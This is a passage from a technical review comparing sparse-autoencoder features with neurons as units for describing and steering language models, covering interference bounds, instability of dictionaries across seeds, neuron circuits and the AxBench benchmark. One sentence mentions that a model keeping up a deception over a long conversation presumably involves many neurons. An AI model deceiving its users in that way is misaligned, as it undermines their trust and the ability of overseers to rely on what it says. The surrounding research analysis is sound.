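The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, so the actual error can be small even when the bound is large. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is at most 2. With ‖U‖ = 1 and δ = 1, the second term of the bound for the Gemma dictionary is at least 13.7, so the bound rules nothing out. It is informative only for much smaller edits or a map U with a smaller norm. Miller and colleagues also simulated 12 features in 8 dimensions, with mean squared overlaps of 0.071, 0.138 and 0.855. As they expected, the error was smallest with the least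 overlap, but the bounds were not tight.

A threshold is the simplest reason errors may stay small. If a later neuron ignores readings below 0.1, a stray reading of 0.02 has no effect on it. Elhage and colleagues point out that when only one feature is present, a ReLU makes negative interference harmless, and a negative offset does the same for small positive interference. In the triangle, adding A when nothing else is present drives the readings for B and C below zero, and the ReLU removes the error by setting them to zero. Thresholds protect present features less well than absent ones. If B is present at strength 1, adding 1 unit of A halves B's reading, and no threshold restores the lost half.

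*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes layers that also repair the readings of present features, provided that each feature is either on or off. They apply the function

round(x) = 3(ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔))

which turns every reading below ⅓ into 0 and every reading above ⅔ into 1. The repair fails when interference moves a reading past the nearer of these limits. It would also erase a deliberate edit that raised an absent feature to only 0.2. There is some evidence that real models do something similar: *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites perturbation experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that point to feature-specific error correction in large language models.

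How often readings stay on the right side of a threshold depends on whether one plans for the worst case or the typical one. Garg and colleagues require accurate readings for every possible combination of K active features. They prove that the number of dimensions must then grow almost with the square of K, and that giving the reader an offset and a nonlinear function does not substantially relax this. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires only that a given combination is very likely to be readable when the directions are random, and finds that dimensions proportional to K are enough. Without noise, the probability that any of the n readings is off by ε or more is at most

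2n exp(−mε²/2K)

With 20 of 65,536 features active at strength 1 in 2,304 dimensions, and ε = 0.5, this is about 7%. A threshold at 0.5 would then separate the active features from the inactive ones at least 93% of the time.

Steering uses up this margin quickly. Among 65,535 random overlaps, the largest is usually about 0.09, so an edit nearly six times as strong as an ordinary active feature is enough by itself to push the closest absent feature past 0.5. Templeton and colleagues tried strengths of up to ten times a feature's maximum. Trained features overlap more with their nearest neighbours than random ones do, so strong edits to them are riskier.

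Some overlap between features may also help the model. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds in small autoencoders that when features are correlated, the network can arrange them so that much of the interference reinforces the signal, while a ReLU with a negative offset suppresses the harmful remainder. Vompa gives "December" and "Christmas" as an example of two features that can share part of their direction for this reason. Strengthening "December" would then also raise the reading for "Christmas". Under the theorem this counts as error, although it is probably the right inference for most texts. The overlap is more of a problem for an operator who wants text about Christmas in July.

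### Training a model around less overlapping features

Miller and colleagues tested whether less overlap between features makes edits cleaner in a real model. They started from an existing Top-k SAE for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further on MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 math word problems with solutions. They added a penalty to the reconstruction loss, equal to λ times the sum of squared overlaps, which they estimated at each step from 1,024 random features. They trained four versions, with λ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26 and fine-tuned the language model around it with low-rank adaptation, a method that trains a small number of additional weights.

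All information in the adapted model passes through the SAE, so no residual can carry information around an edit. This matches the theorem's first assumption. It also means that the results apply to a model rebuilt for editing and are only weak evidence about edits to Gemma as Google released it. Rebuilding the model did little harm to its performance on the task, since accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly between penalties.

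For the main test, they found 12 features that stand for male first names and chose 30 problems about men. Wherever the feature for the name in the problem was active, they set it to zero and set another name's feature to 200. Replacing each of the 12 names with each of the other 11 in all 30 problems gave 3,960 swaps. They tried values from 10 to 500 and chose 200 because the old name remained in at most 1% of the outputs at values of 100 or more.

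The share of outputs containing the new name rose with each increase in λ, from 62.2% without a penalty to 74.9% with the strictest one. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same. These percentages measure how often the intended change happened. Two other measures show more directly whether everything else stayed the same. The first is the share of the original solution's tokens that reappear in the same order after the swap. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the features active in the two solutions, which is zero when the model uses the same features equally often.

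| Penalty λ | Share of original tokens kept | Divergence in features used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty gives the best value on both measures, but the margins are small, and the confidence intervals for the share of tokens at penalties of 0 and 10⁻⁴ intersect slightly. The two middle penalties do worse than no penalty, even though they reduced the overlap. If overlap were the main cause of side effects, one would expect the results to improve steadily as it decreased. Even at best, more than a fifth of the original tokens do not reappear, which seems like a lot for replacing one name.

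Swapping other concepts also gave mixed results. For animals, the strictest penalty raised the share of correct insertions from 90.6% to 93.4%, and accuracy from 62.8% to 72.5%. For locations, at the same strength of 200, it lowered correct insertions from 60.0% to 56.4%. Miller and colleagues say the figures for locations are low because solutions often don't need to mention where the story takes place. In Llama 3.2 1B, with a dictionary of 14,336 features, stricter penalties again led to more correct names, and the two strictest also removed the old name more reliably.

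The steady accuracy is weaker evidence of isolation than it appears. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, a name does not affect the answer to a sum, so a model could get the sum right even if the edit somewhat disturbed other features. A stronger test would replace a feature for "twice" with one for "three times" and check that the answer changes to the correct new value while the rest of the solution stays the same. The model with the strictest penalty also used only about two thirds as many features as the model without one, and having fewer features in the same space reduces interference by itself. Finally, each penalty was tried on only one dictionary per model, so the confidence intervals reflect the choice of problems but not the variation between training runs.

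### Whether there is one right dictionary

If two dictionaries describe the same activations equally well, changing one feature alone means a different edit in each, so the operator needs a reason to prefer one dictionary.

The best-known negative result comes from older work on disentangled representations. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data cannot reveal the underlying factors without further assumptions about the data and the learning method. A simple case shows why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution, and define

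u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Then u and v are also independent and standard normal. The data give no reason to prefer one pair over the other, but changing z₁ changes both u and v. The theorem shows more generally that any independent factors with a probability density have infinitely many such rewritings in which every new coordinate depends on every old one.

The theorem does not rule out success with SAEs, because sparsity is the kind of further assumption it shows is needed. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are never active together. Whenever either one is active, both u and v are nonzero, so a sparsity penalty favours the original pair. The theorem also does not apply to a feature that is exactly zero most of the time, because such a feature has no probability density. The experiments in the same paper are perhaps more worrying. Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 image models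 with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the method, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

Sparsity helps only if few enough features are active. By a classical result that Miller and colleagues restate, an activation has just one description in terms of at most K features from a given dictionary if

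K < ½(1 + 1/μ_max)

where μ_max is the largest overlap, ignoring sign, between any two features. For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound puts μ_max at no less than 0.02, so the guarantee can never cover more than 24 active features. With a largest overlap of 0.1 it covers five. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so descriptions with more features may still be unique, but nothing in this result promises it.

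### What changes between training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder direction. By this measure, 42% of features were shared in SAEs with 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, and 30% in SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia features appeared in just one SAE, and many of those had clear descriptions. The fraction of shared features was higher for SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty than for Top-k SAEs, and lower for larger dictionaries than for smaller ones.

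A cosine threshold of 0.7 is a loose criterion for calling two features "shared" if the goal is control. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so about half of one feature's squared length can be orthogonal to the other feature. Adding one instead of the other could have noticeably different side effects.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. They compared only decoder directions, though, and their dictionaries were smaller. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's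 predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones were less active.

The unstable features as a group spanned nearly the same region of activation space in each run, but each SAE divided that region differently. An operator could therefore train several SAEs and edit only the features that recur. Where features do not recur, it may be safer to edit the whole region as a unit, though the edit would be coarser.

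### Splitting, absorption and the atomic theory

The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. A larger SAE can replace one broad feature of a smaller SAE with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Some carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, while others could replace features it already had. Leask and colleagues concluded that no size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and suggested choosing the size to suit the task.

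Splitting and absorption both occur because SAE training rewards sparsity. Suppose a model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" as separate directions, and "pet" is active whenever either of the others is. An SAE that describes "dog" correctly must use two features, "pet" and "dog". It can use only one if it learns a feature whose direction is the sum of the two. If it does the same for "cat", the general "pet" feature disappears or does not activate on dogs and cats. An operator who then removes the "dog" feature also removes "pet".

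Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this is temporary. They start from the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and assume that each activation is exactly a sum of at most K out of M feature directions and that the features can be read back from it reliably. If the combinations of features in the data are also varied enough, they prove that these directions, or atoms, are unique in the sense that no other dictionary that describes the activations exactly can use fewer features per input, and one with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least twice as many per input.

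They also prove that an SAE too small to hold all the atoms still recovers the most common ones, if it allows the right number of active features. An atom is guaranteed to be recovered when it occurs often enough compared with all the atoms that do not fit combined. This would explain much of the disagreement between SAEs, since common atoms should recur while the rest of the dictionary can vary. It also fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features are active less often.

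Peng and colleagues tested the theory on SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. In SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions in one model and 69.4% in the other had a match in every larger SAE, again at a cosine of 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, mostly gave match rates of 0% and never more than 15%.

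They also found that a general feature that had split could recover in a larger SAE. In an SAE with 512 features, a general feature for words starting with "a" detected 96% of the words starting with "ab". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature detected only 24% of them, because a narrower "ab" feature had taken over. With 131,072 features, the general feature detected 95% again, alongside the narrow one. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active features, so too strict a limit on active features may cause much of the observed splitting. Features for words with a given beginning also overlapped less in the largest SAE, where their median cosine was 0.008, compared with 0.144 in an SAE with about 32,000 features. This suggests that some of the clustering comes from badly sized dictionaries.

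This is the best available reply to the claim that SAE features are arbitrary, but it offers limited support for feature-level control. Both models tested, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search and do not generate text. Peng and colleagues did not edit any features, and they suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test the theory. About 30% of the directions in the medium-sized SAEs had no lasting match, and the proofs assume the linear structure whose existence in language models is disputed.

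The theory also promises less for features arranged in hierarchies, and those are the ones most prone to absorption. If "dog" is active only when "pet" is, then for any λ ≥ 0

z_pet a_pet + z_dog a_dog = (z_pet + λz_dog) a_pet + z_dog (a_dog − λa_pet)

where a_pet and a_dog are the two atoms. Both sides describe the same activation with the same number of features, active on the same texts. What Peng and colleagues prove for hierarchies is that a large enough SAE recovers when each feature is active. The direction remains open, and steering depends on the direction. Adding a_dog strengthens "dog" and leaves "pet" as it was, whereas adding a_dog − λa_pet strengthens "dog" and weakens "pet". The two features would be active on exactly the same texts, so a description based on those texts could not tell the operator which of the two edits to expect.

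## Experiments that compare neurons with learned features

A dictionary of features changes with its size, training text and random seed, and it always leaves a reconstruction residual. Neurons have none of these problems because they are part of the model, and using them requires no further training. Features are worth the extra work only if neurons are clearly worse for control. Many researchers assumed after 2023 that neurons were worse, but several teams challenged this assumption in 2026.

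An operator can edit a neuron in the same ways as a feature, since each has one varying value and one fixed output vector. However, many papers also use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream or of a block's output, and those coordinates are arbitrary. Several results that people cite as evidence against neurons are about these coordinates instead.

### Early comparisons of descriptions

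Bricken and colleagues tested neurons in the strict sense. A person scored neurons and features from their one-layer transformer on a rubric with a maximum of 14 points. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Nick Cammarata, who started an automated project at OpenAI, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure that same year.

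Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used language models to score units. GPT-4 read five text fragments that strongly activated a unit and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the unit's value on every token of ten other fragments, half of them with high values and half chosen at random. The unit's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. One feature, which GPT-4 described as the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

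The team scored 150 units of each kind at each layer of the residual stream in a small model. Features scored much higher than coordinates, random directions and principal components in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 they only matched independent component analysis, an older method for finding directions without labels, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage.

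In this experiment the coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, as one would expect of arbitrary axes, so the result is little evidence about neurons. Cunningham and colleagues also applied their method to the MLP blocks, with what they call mixed success. Many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never became active. A dictionary with twice as many features as neurons could have fewer than half of its features active enough to describe, leaving no more usable units than the block already had.

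They also tested edits on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They took feature values from a version with a different name, inserted them into the original run, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the other version. Features needed fewer and smaller changes than principal components. The team did not try the same edit with neurons, so the result doesn't show whether features or neurons give better control.

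### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In a direct test of control, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could rely on either gender or profession. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it got only 61.9% of the professions right. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender.

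Their repair method, SHIFT, needs no further labels. The team first estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training set, which gave them a list of 67 features. For each feature, they read the texts on which it was most active and checked which tokens' probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the task, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set those 55 to zero.

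Marks and colleagues planned to repeat the procedure with neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. They then gave the neurons an unfair advantage by using the labels in the balanced set to find the 55 with the most influence on gender, and fixed each at its average value. They also used the same labels to choose 55 features, to see how well a person's judgement compares with selection based on them.

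| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
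| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about half the time. The worst group is the one of the four groups (male nurses, for example) that the classifier got wrong most often. Removing features that a person had judged irrelevant nearly stopped the classifier from using gender, and after further training it was about as good as one that had seen balanced data. This is strong evidence that descriptions of features can guide a useful edit. People could read the descriptions to find what the classifier had wrongly learned, without knowing it in advance.

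The comparison with neurons is weaker than it looks. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" to mean any coordinate of the residual stream or of a block's output, with or without a nonlinear function before it. So they compared features with arbitrary units, and it is not surprising that nobody could interpret those units. Removing 55 features and removing 55 neurons are also unequal interventions. The residual stream of Pythia-70M has 512 coordinates, and removing one feature can change all of them at that point, while removing one coordinate changes only that coordinate. Marks and colleagues also set the removed features to zero but the removed neurons to their averages.

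### Smaller circuits from a different definition of a neuron

Marks and colleagues also compared how many units it takes to account for a behaviour. They chose subject–verb agreement, where the model must prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". A set of units that accounts for a behaviour is called a circuit, and its faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form. M is the whole model, C is the model with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average, and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Fewer than 100 features and error terms gave most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 coordinates were needed to reach half of it.

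*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated this comparison in Llama 3.1 8B and reached a different conclusion after two changes. The team took neurons from inside the MLP block, before the matrix W₂ mixes their values into the block's output. This alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates. Features still had a modest lead. The second change concerned how to rank the units. Both the old and the new method estimate the effect of a unit v by

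effect of v ≈ (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where x and x′ are two sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. The old method averages the derivative over several steps between the two values. The new one, called RelP, computes it once in a simplified copy of the model in which the nonlinear parts are frozen at their values for that sentence. With RelP, about 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the behaviour, and removing them nearly abolished it. That is about as compact as the feature circuits.

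This result undoes the main numerical argument from 2024, at least for grammar, though neurons only tied with features. The tie also depends on the ranking method, because RelP improved the results a good deal for neurons, slightly for features of the MLP output, and not at all for features of the residual stream. The features came from one public set of SAEs with eight features per dimension, and a better dictionary might have given better results. Neurons do have one clear advantage, which is that their circuits have no error terms. Feature circuits usually include these terms to account for whatever the SAE missed, and nobody can interpret them.

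In the debate that followed, people tend to conflate three claims: that people can describe what neurons do, that operators can steer a model with them, and that an operator can change one neuron without disturbing other behaviours. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others. For example, an accurately described neuron may have almost no effect on the output, and changing a neuron that has a large effect may also disrupt other behaviours.

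### Describing neurons

Modern MLP blocks compute a neuron's value as a product,

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · h) × (uᵢ · h)

where gᵢ and uᵢ are learned vectors and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate that is open or nearly closed, and the second can have either sign. One neuron can therefore add its output vector on some tokens and subtract it on others. In an essay from October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats each sign as a separate unit called a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related ones. Another 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

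Cammarata proposes that a neuron develops during training by adding patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture to someone who sees only the first and last patterns. On this view, superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous early examples of such neurons, at least in the image classifier InceptionV1. Almost no neuron in that network's last layer was easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same.

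The 90% figure is imprecise, as the essay acknowledges, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, activates strongly for the Titanic but also weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much those weak activations matter in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its values, which were also the easiest to describe.

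AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. The Titanic neuron does not fire on most random text, so a description that mentioned only ships might well pass. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues disabled a neuron, replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The predicted values repaired 73% of the damage that this procedure could have repaired. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

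The descriptions contain real information about neurons, much more than the scores from 2023 would suggest. Some of the change is probably due to how the descriptions are produced. In 2023 a single model read five fragments, but by late 2026 agents could form a hypothesis, test it and revise it. Descriptions of features might improve just as much with this method. Tigges and colleagues still regard some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

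Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, focus on what a neuron adds rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John", although it seems polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description based on when the neuron is active did not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

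### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues had reported their sparsity figures for one model, so within weeks *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied with tests of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through every neuron.

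| Family of dense models | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share in Gemma 3 falling from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed on each token still rose steeply. Whether this makes large models "cleaner" depends on the purpose. It is easier to work out what one neuron is for when most neurons are irrelevant to a given token, but fully explaining one prediction requires covering more neurons in a larger model.

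The model that Tigges and colleagues chose also makes neurons look somewhat better. It has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left that expert untouched. Counting the shared expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, though 12% would be enough if one ranked all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons look unusually selective partly because the models send similar tokens to the same expert. When a simple clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

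Another complaint is that neuron circuits have explained only simple behaviour. The agreement task involves choosing between two forms of a verb. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* returned 257 neurons. The team used 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions to explain the circuit, but the other 234 also contributed to the answer. The paper acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Refusing a request or keeping up a deception over a long conversation presumably involves many more.

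The complaint is fair, but it also applies to features. To get a feature circuit small enough to annotate by hand, Marks and colleagues raised their threshold until 86 units remained. That circuit, again for subject–verb agreement, had a faithfulness of 0.21, so it left most of the behaviour unexplained.

### Steering with neurons

The Dallas experiment also tested whether the neurons do what their descriptions suggest. The team sorted the 23 neurons into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital, and multiplied each group's values by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, intervening on a single neuron in layer 23 changed the answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from Austin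 to Texas.

A neuron's output vector can also serve as an ordinary steering vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. The chosen vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods. The same neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Since neurons need no training or labels, steering about as well as trained methods counts in their favour, and anyone who proposes a dictionary for steering now has to show that it does better than the model's own neurons.

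The largest effects from the fewest units come from Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*. They wanted a model to carry out a task, such as translating a word into French or picking the fruit from a list, without seeing any worked examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Record each neuron's average value on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none, and take the difference.
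2. Multiply the difference by a gradient, which estimates how much that change would favour the right answer.
3. Keep the neurons with the largest estimated effects.
4. Revise both the selection and the strength of each change over as many as 50 rounds, each time starting from the model as already edited.

Across 12 tasks and three models, changing 64 neurons (fewer than 0.1% of those available) gave average accuracies between 86% and 98%. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on the six tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt rose from 2% to 89%. Function vectors, dense steering vectors built from the outputs of attention heads, reached 57% even at the best layer for each task. Often, 4 to 32 neurons were enough.

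These neurons are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, recorded before the model projects them into the residual stream, rather than MLP neurons. Such coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the stream, and for the same reason. An optimiser choosing freely among tens of thousands of units therefore seems able to steer well with a handful of them, whether or not each stands for a concept. The steering method is impressive, but the result is weak evidence that neurons are the right units for understanding.

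An anonymous website, the *Neuron Persona Library*, reports a similar result from an experiment on all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B. The experiment pushed each neuron up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. The pushes were very large, starting at 1.25 times the typical length of the activation itself. The experiment used only one prompt, and another model sorted the replies. There was no comparison with random directions of the same length, so it is unclear whether neurons are special or whether any large enough push would produce similar personas.

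### Changing one neuron alone

The evidence for neurons is weakest on isolation, because most of the experiments above measured only the intended effect. A circuit that is faithful and complete for verb agreement may contain neurons that the model also relies on for dates or French, and measuring faithfulness and completeness would not reveal this.

Neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, but this does not show that editing a neuron affects only one behavior, because the same neuron can be active in unrelated contexts. The neuron that promotes "John" does so in text about the password cracker and in text about the Gospel. Switching it off everywhere to make the model less helpful about cracking passwords would also remove some support for the right answer about the Gospel. Knowing that the neuron promotes "John" makes this side effect easier to foresee but does not prevent it.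 Cammarata's offshoots have the same problem, since an edit to the neuron for "diy" also affects "do it yourself".

How often this happens depends on how often the model needs each neuron. The largest Gemma 3 model must keep 21.5% of its neurons on every token, so the average neuron is needed on about one token in five. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figure would be about one in eight. The dictionary that Miller and colleagues used activates 20 of 65,536 features per token, so its average feature is active on about one token in 3,300, and an edit to it has far fewer chances to interfere. This is perhaps the best remaining argument for features, although the neurons and features do not describe the model equally well. Only the neurons were held to a 2.9% rise in loss. Many neurons also matter far less often than one token in five.

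A single neuron can also have too little effect. A residual-stream feature combines what all earlier layers have written about a concept, whereas a neuron contributes only part of that. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. Switching off one of them may leave other behaviours unharmed only because that neuron does very little. An operator who wants a large effect has to edit a group of neurons and consider the side effects of the whole edit.

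In experiments on groups of neurons, Ernst and colleagues found that even among the 16 neurons with the largest expected benefit for translation into French, some made the right answer less likely when changed alone. The best strength for one neuron also depended on how they changed another. In a second experiment, they steered Gemma 2 9B towards 150 concepts, using 256 neurons for each. Eighty-one neurons each appeared in more than 80% of the interventions, for concepts as different as points of grammar and personal struggles. Up to a third of a typical edit thus consisted of neurons that help bring concepts into the text in general, so a small edit can be far from specific to its concept. These neurons are attention-head coordinates, so the numbers may not carry over to MLP neurons.

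The Texas group is the most encouraging case for isolation. With it suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state, so the step that turns a state into its capital kept working. This result comes from one prompt, and the team chose the strength for each group separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does not report how the same edit affects questions about other topics, such as Texan history or cattle.

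### What a fair comparison must hold equal

The neurons and features being compared have to come from the same place in the model. Neurons are values inside the MLP blocks, so their natural counterpart is a dictionary trained on the same blocks. Features from the residual stream summarise the output of many layers, so fewer of them will be needed, whatever their quality. The two sets should also account for the model equally well. Leaving out the error term makes a dictionary look sparser than it is, and leaving out the shared expert can make the neuron count look smaller.

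The rule for choosing units matters just as much. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that detect something in the input from features that raise the probability of particular outputs, and finds that one feature rarely does both. The first kind tends to be in earlier layers and the second in later ones. If an experimenter picks features by the texts that activate them but picks neurons by their effect on the output, the neurons will steer better because of how they were chosen. Shone and Dunlap considered both criteria when choosing neurons, so features should be chosen the same way. Access to labels must also match. In SHIFT, the neuron method used labels that the person working with features did not have, and in Distributed Sparse Interventions an optimiser tuned the neurons on examples of the task.

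The number of candidates also affects the outcome. Reporting the best of 442,368 neurons is more likely to turn up a good result by chance than reporting the best of 16,000 features in one dictionary. The same agents, with the same budget, should describe both the neuron and the feature and face the same test, preferably one that uses near misses instead of random text.

Removing 55 neurons and 55 features matches the two edits on a number that has no particular meaning. It makes more sense to adjust their strength until both have the same effect on the intended behaviour, and then to compare what else has changed. Strength matters because one vector can do quite different things at different sizes. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows this with a vector that steers a model towards four tasks at four strengths.

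A SHIFT experiment that met these conditions would use a current model, neurons from inside its MLP blocks, and descriptions of equal quality for neurons and features. People would read the descriptions and remove units of each kind until the classifier relied equally little on gender. They would then compare the two kinds by the accuracy that remained on professions and on unrelated tasks. None of the studies above ran such a test. The 2026 experiments have weakened the case against describing neurons and steering with them, but have not settled whether features are easier to change in isolation.

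## Benchmarks of feature steering against other methods

Prompting, fine-tuning and difference-in-means vectors are alternatives to feature steering that don't require a dictionary. In January 2025, *AxBench* compared these methods with SAE features on one task, getting a model to bring a given concept into its answers. SAE features did much worse than demonstrations such as Golden Gate Claude had suggested. Researchers have since debated whether features are poor controls or the benchmark used the wrong features.

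### How AxBench scores a method

The benchmark used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, along with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for these models. It tested two layers in each model:

1. For each layer, the team drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with automatically written descriptions. Each concept was therefore the description of a particular feature.
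2. A language model wrote 72 answers that brought in the concept, and others that avoided it. Methods that need training examples learned from these.
3. Each method steered the model towards the concept while it answered ten everyday instructions. Methods with an adjustable strength ran at 14 strengths.
4. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept (C), whether it related to the instruction (I) and whether it was fluent (F).
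5. The team picked the strength with the best score on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

An answer's overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or 0 if any of them is 0:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

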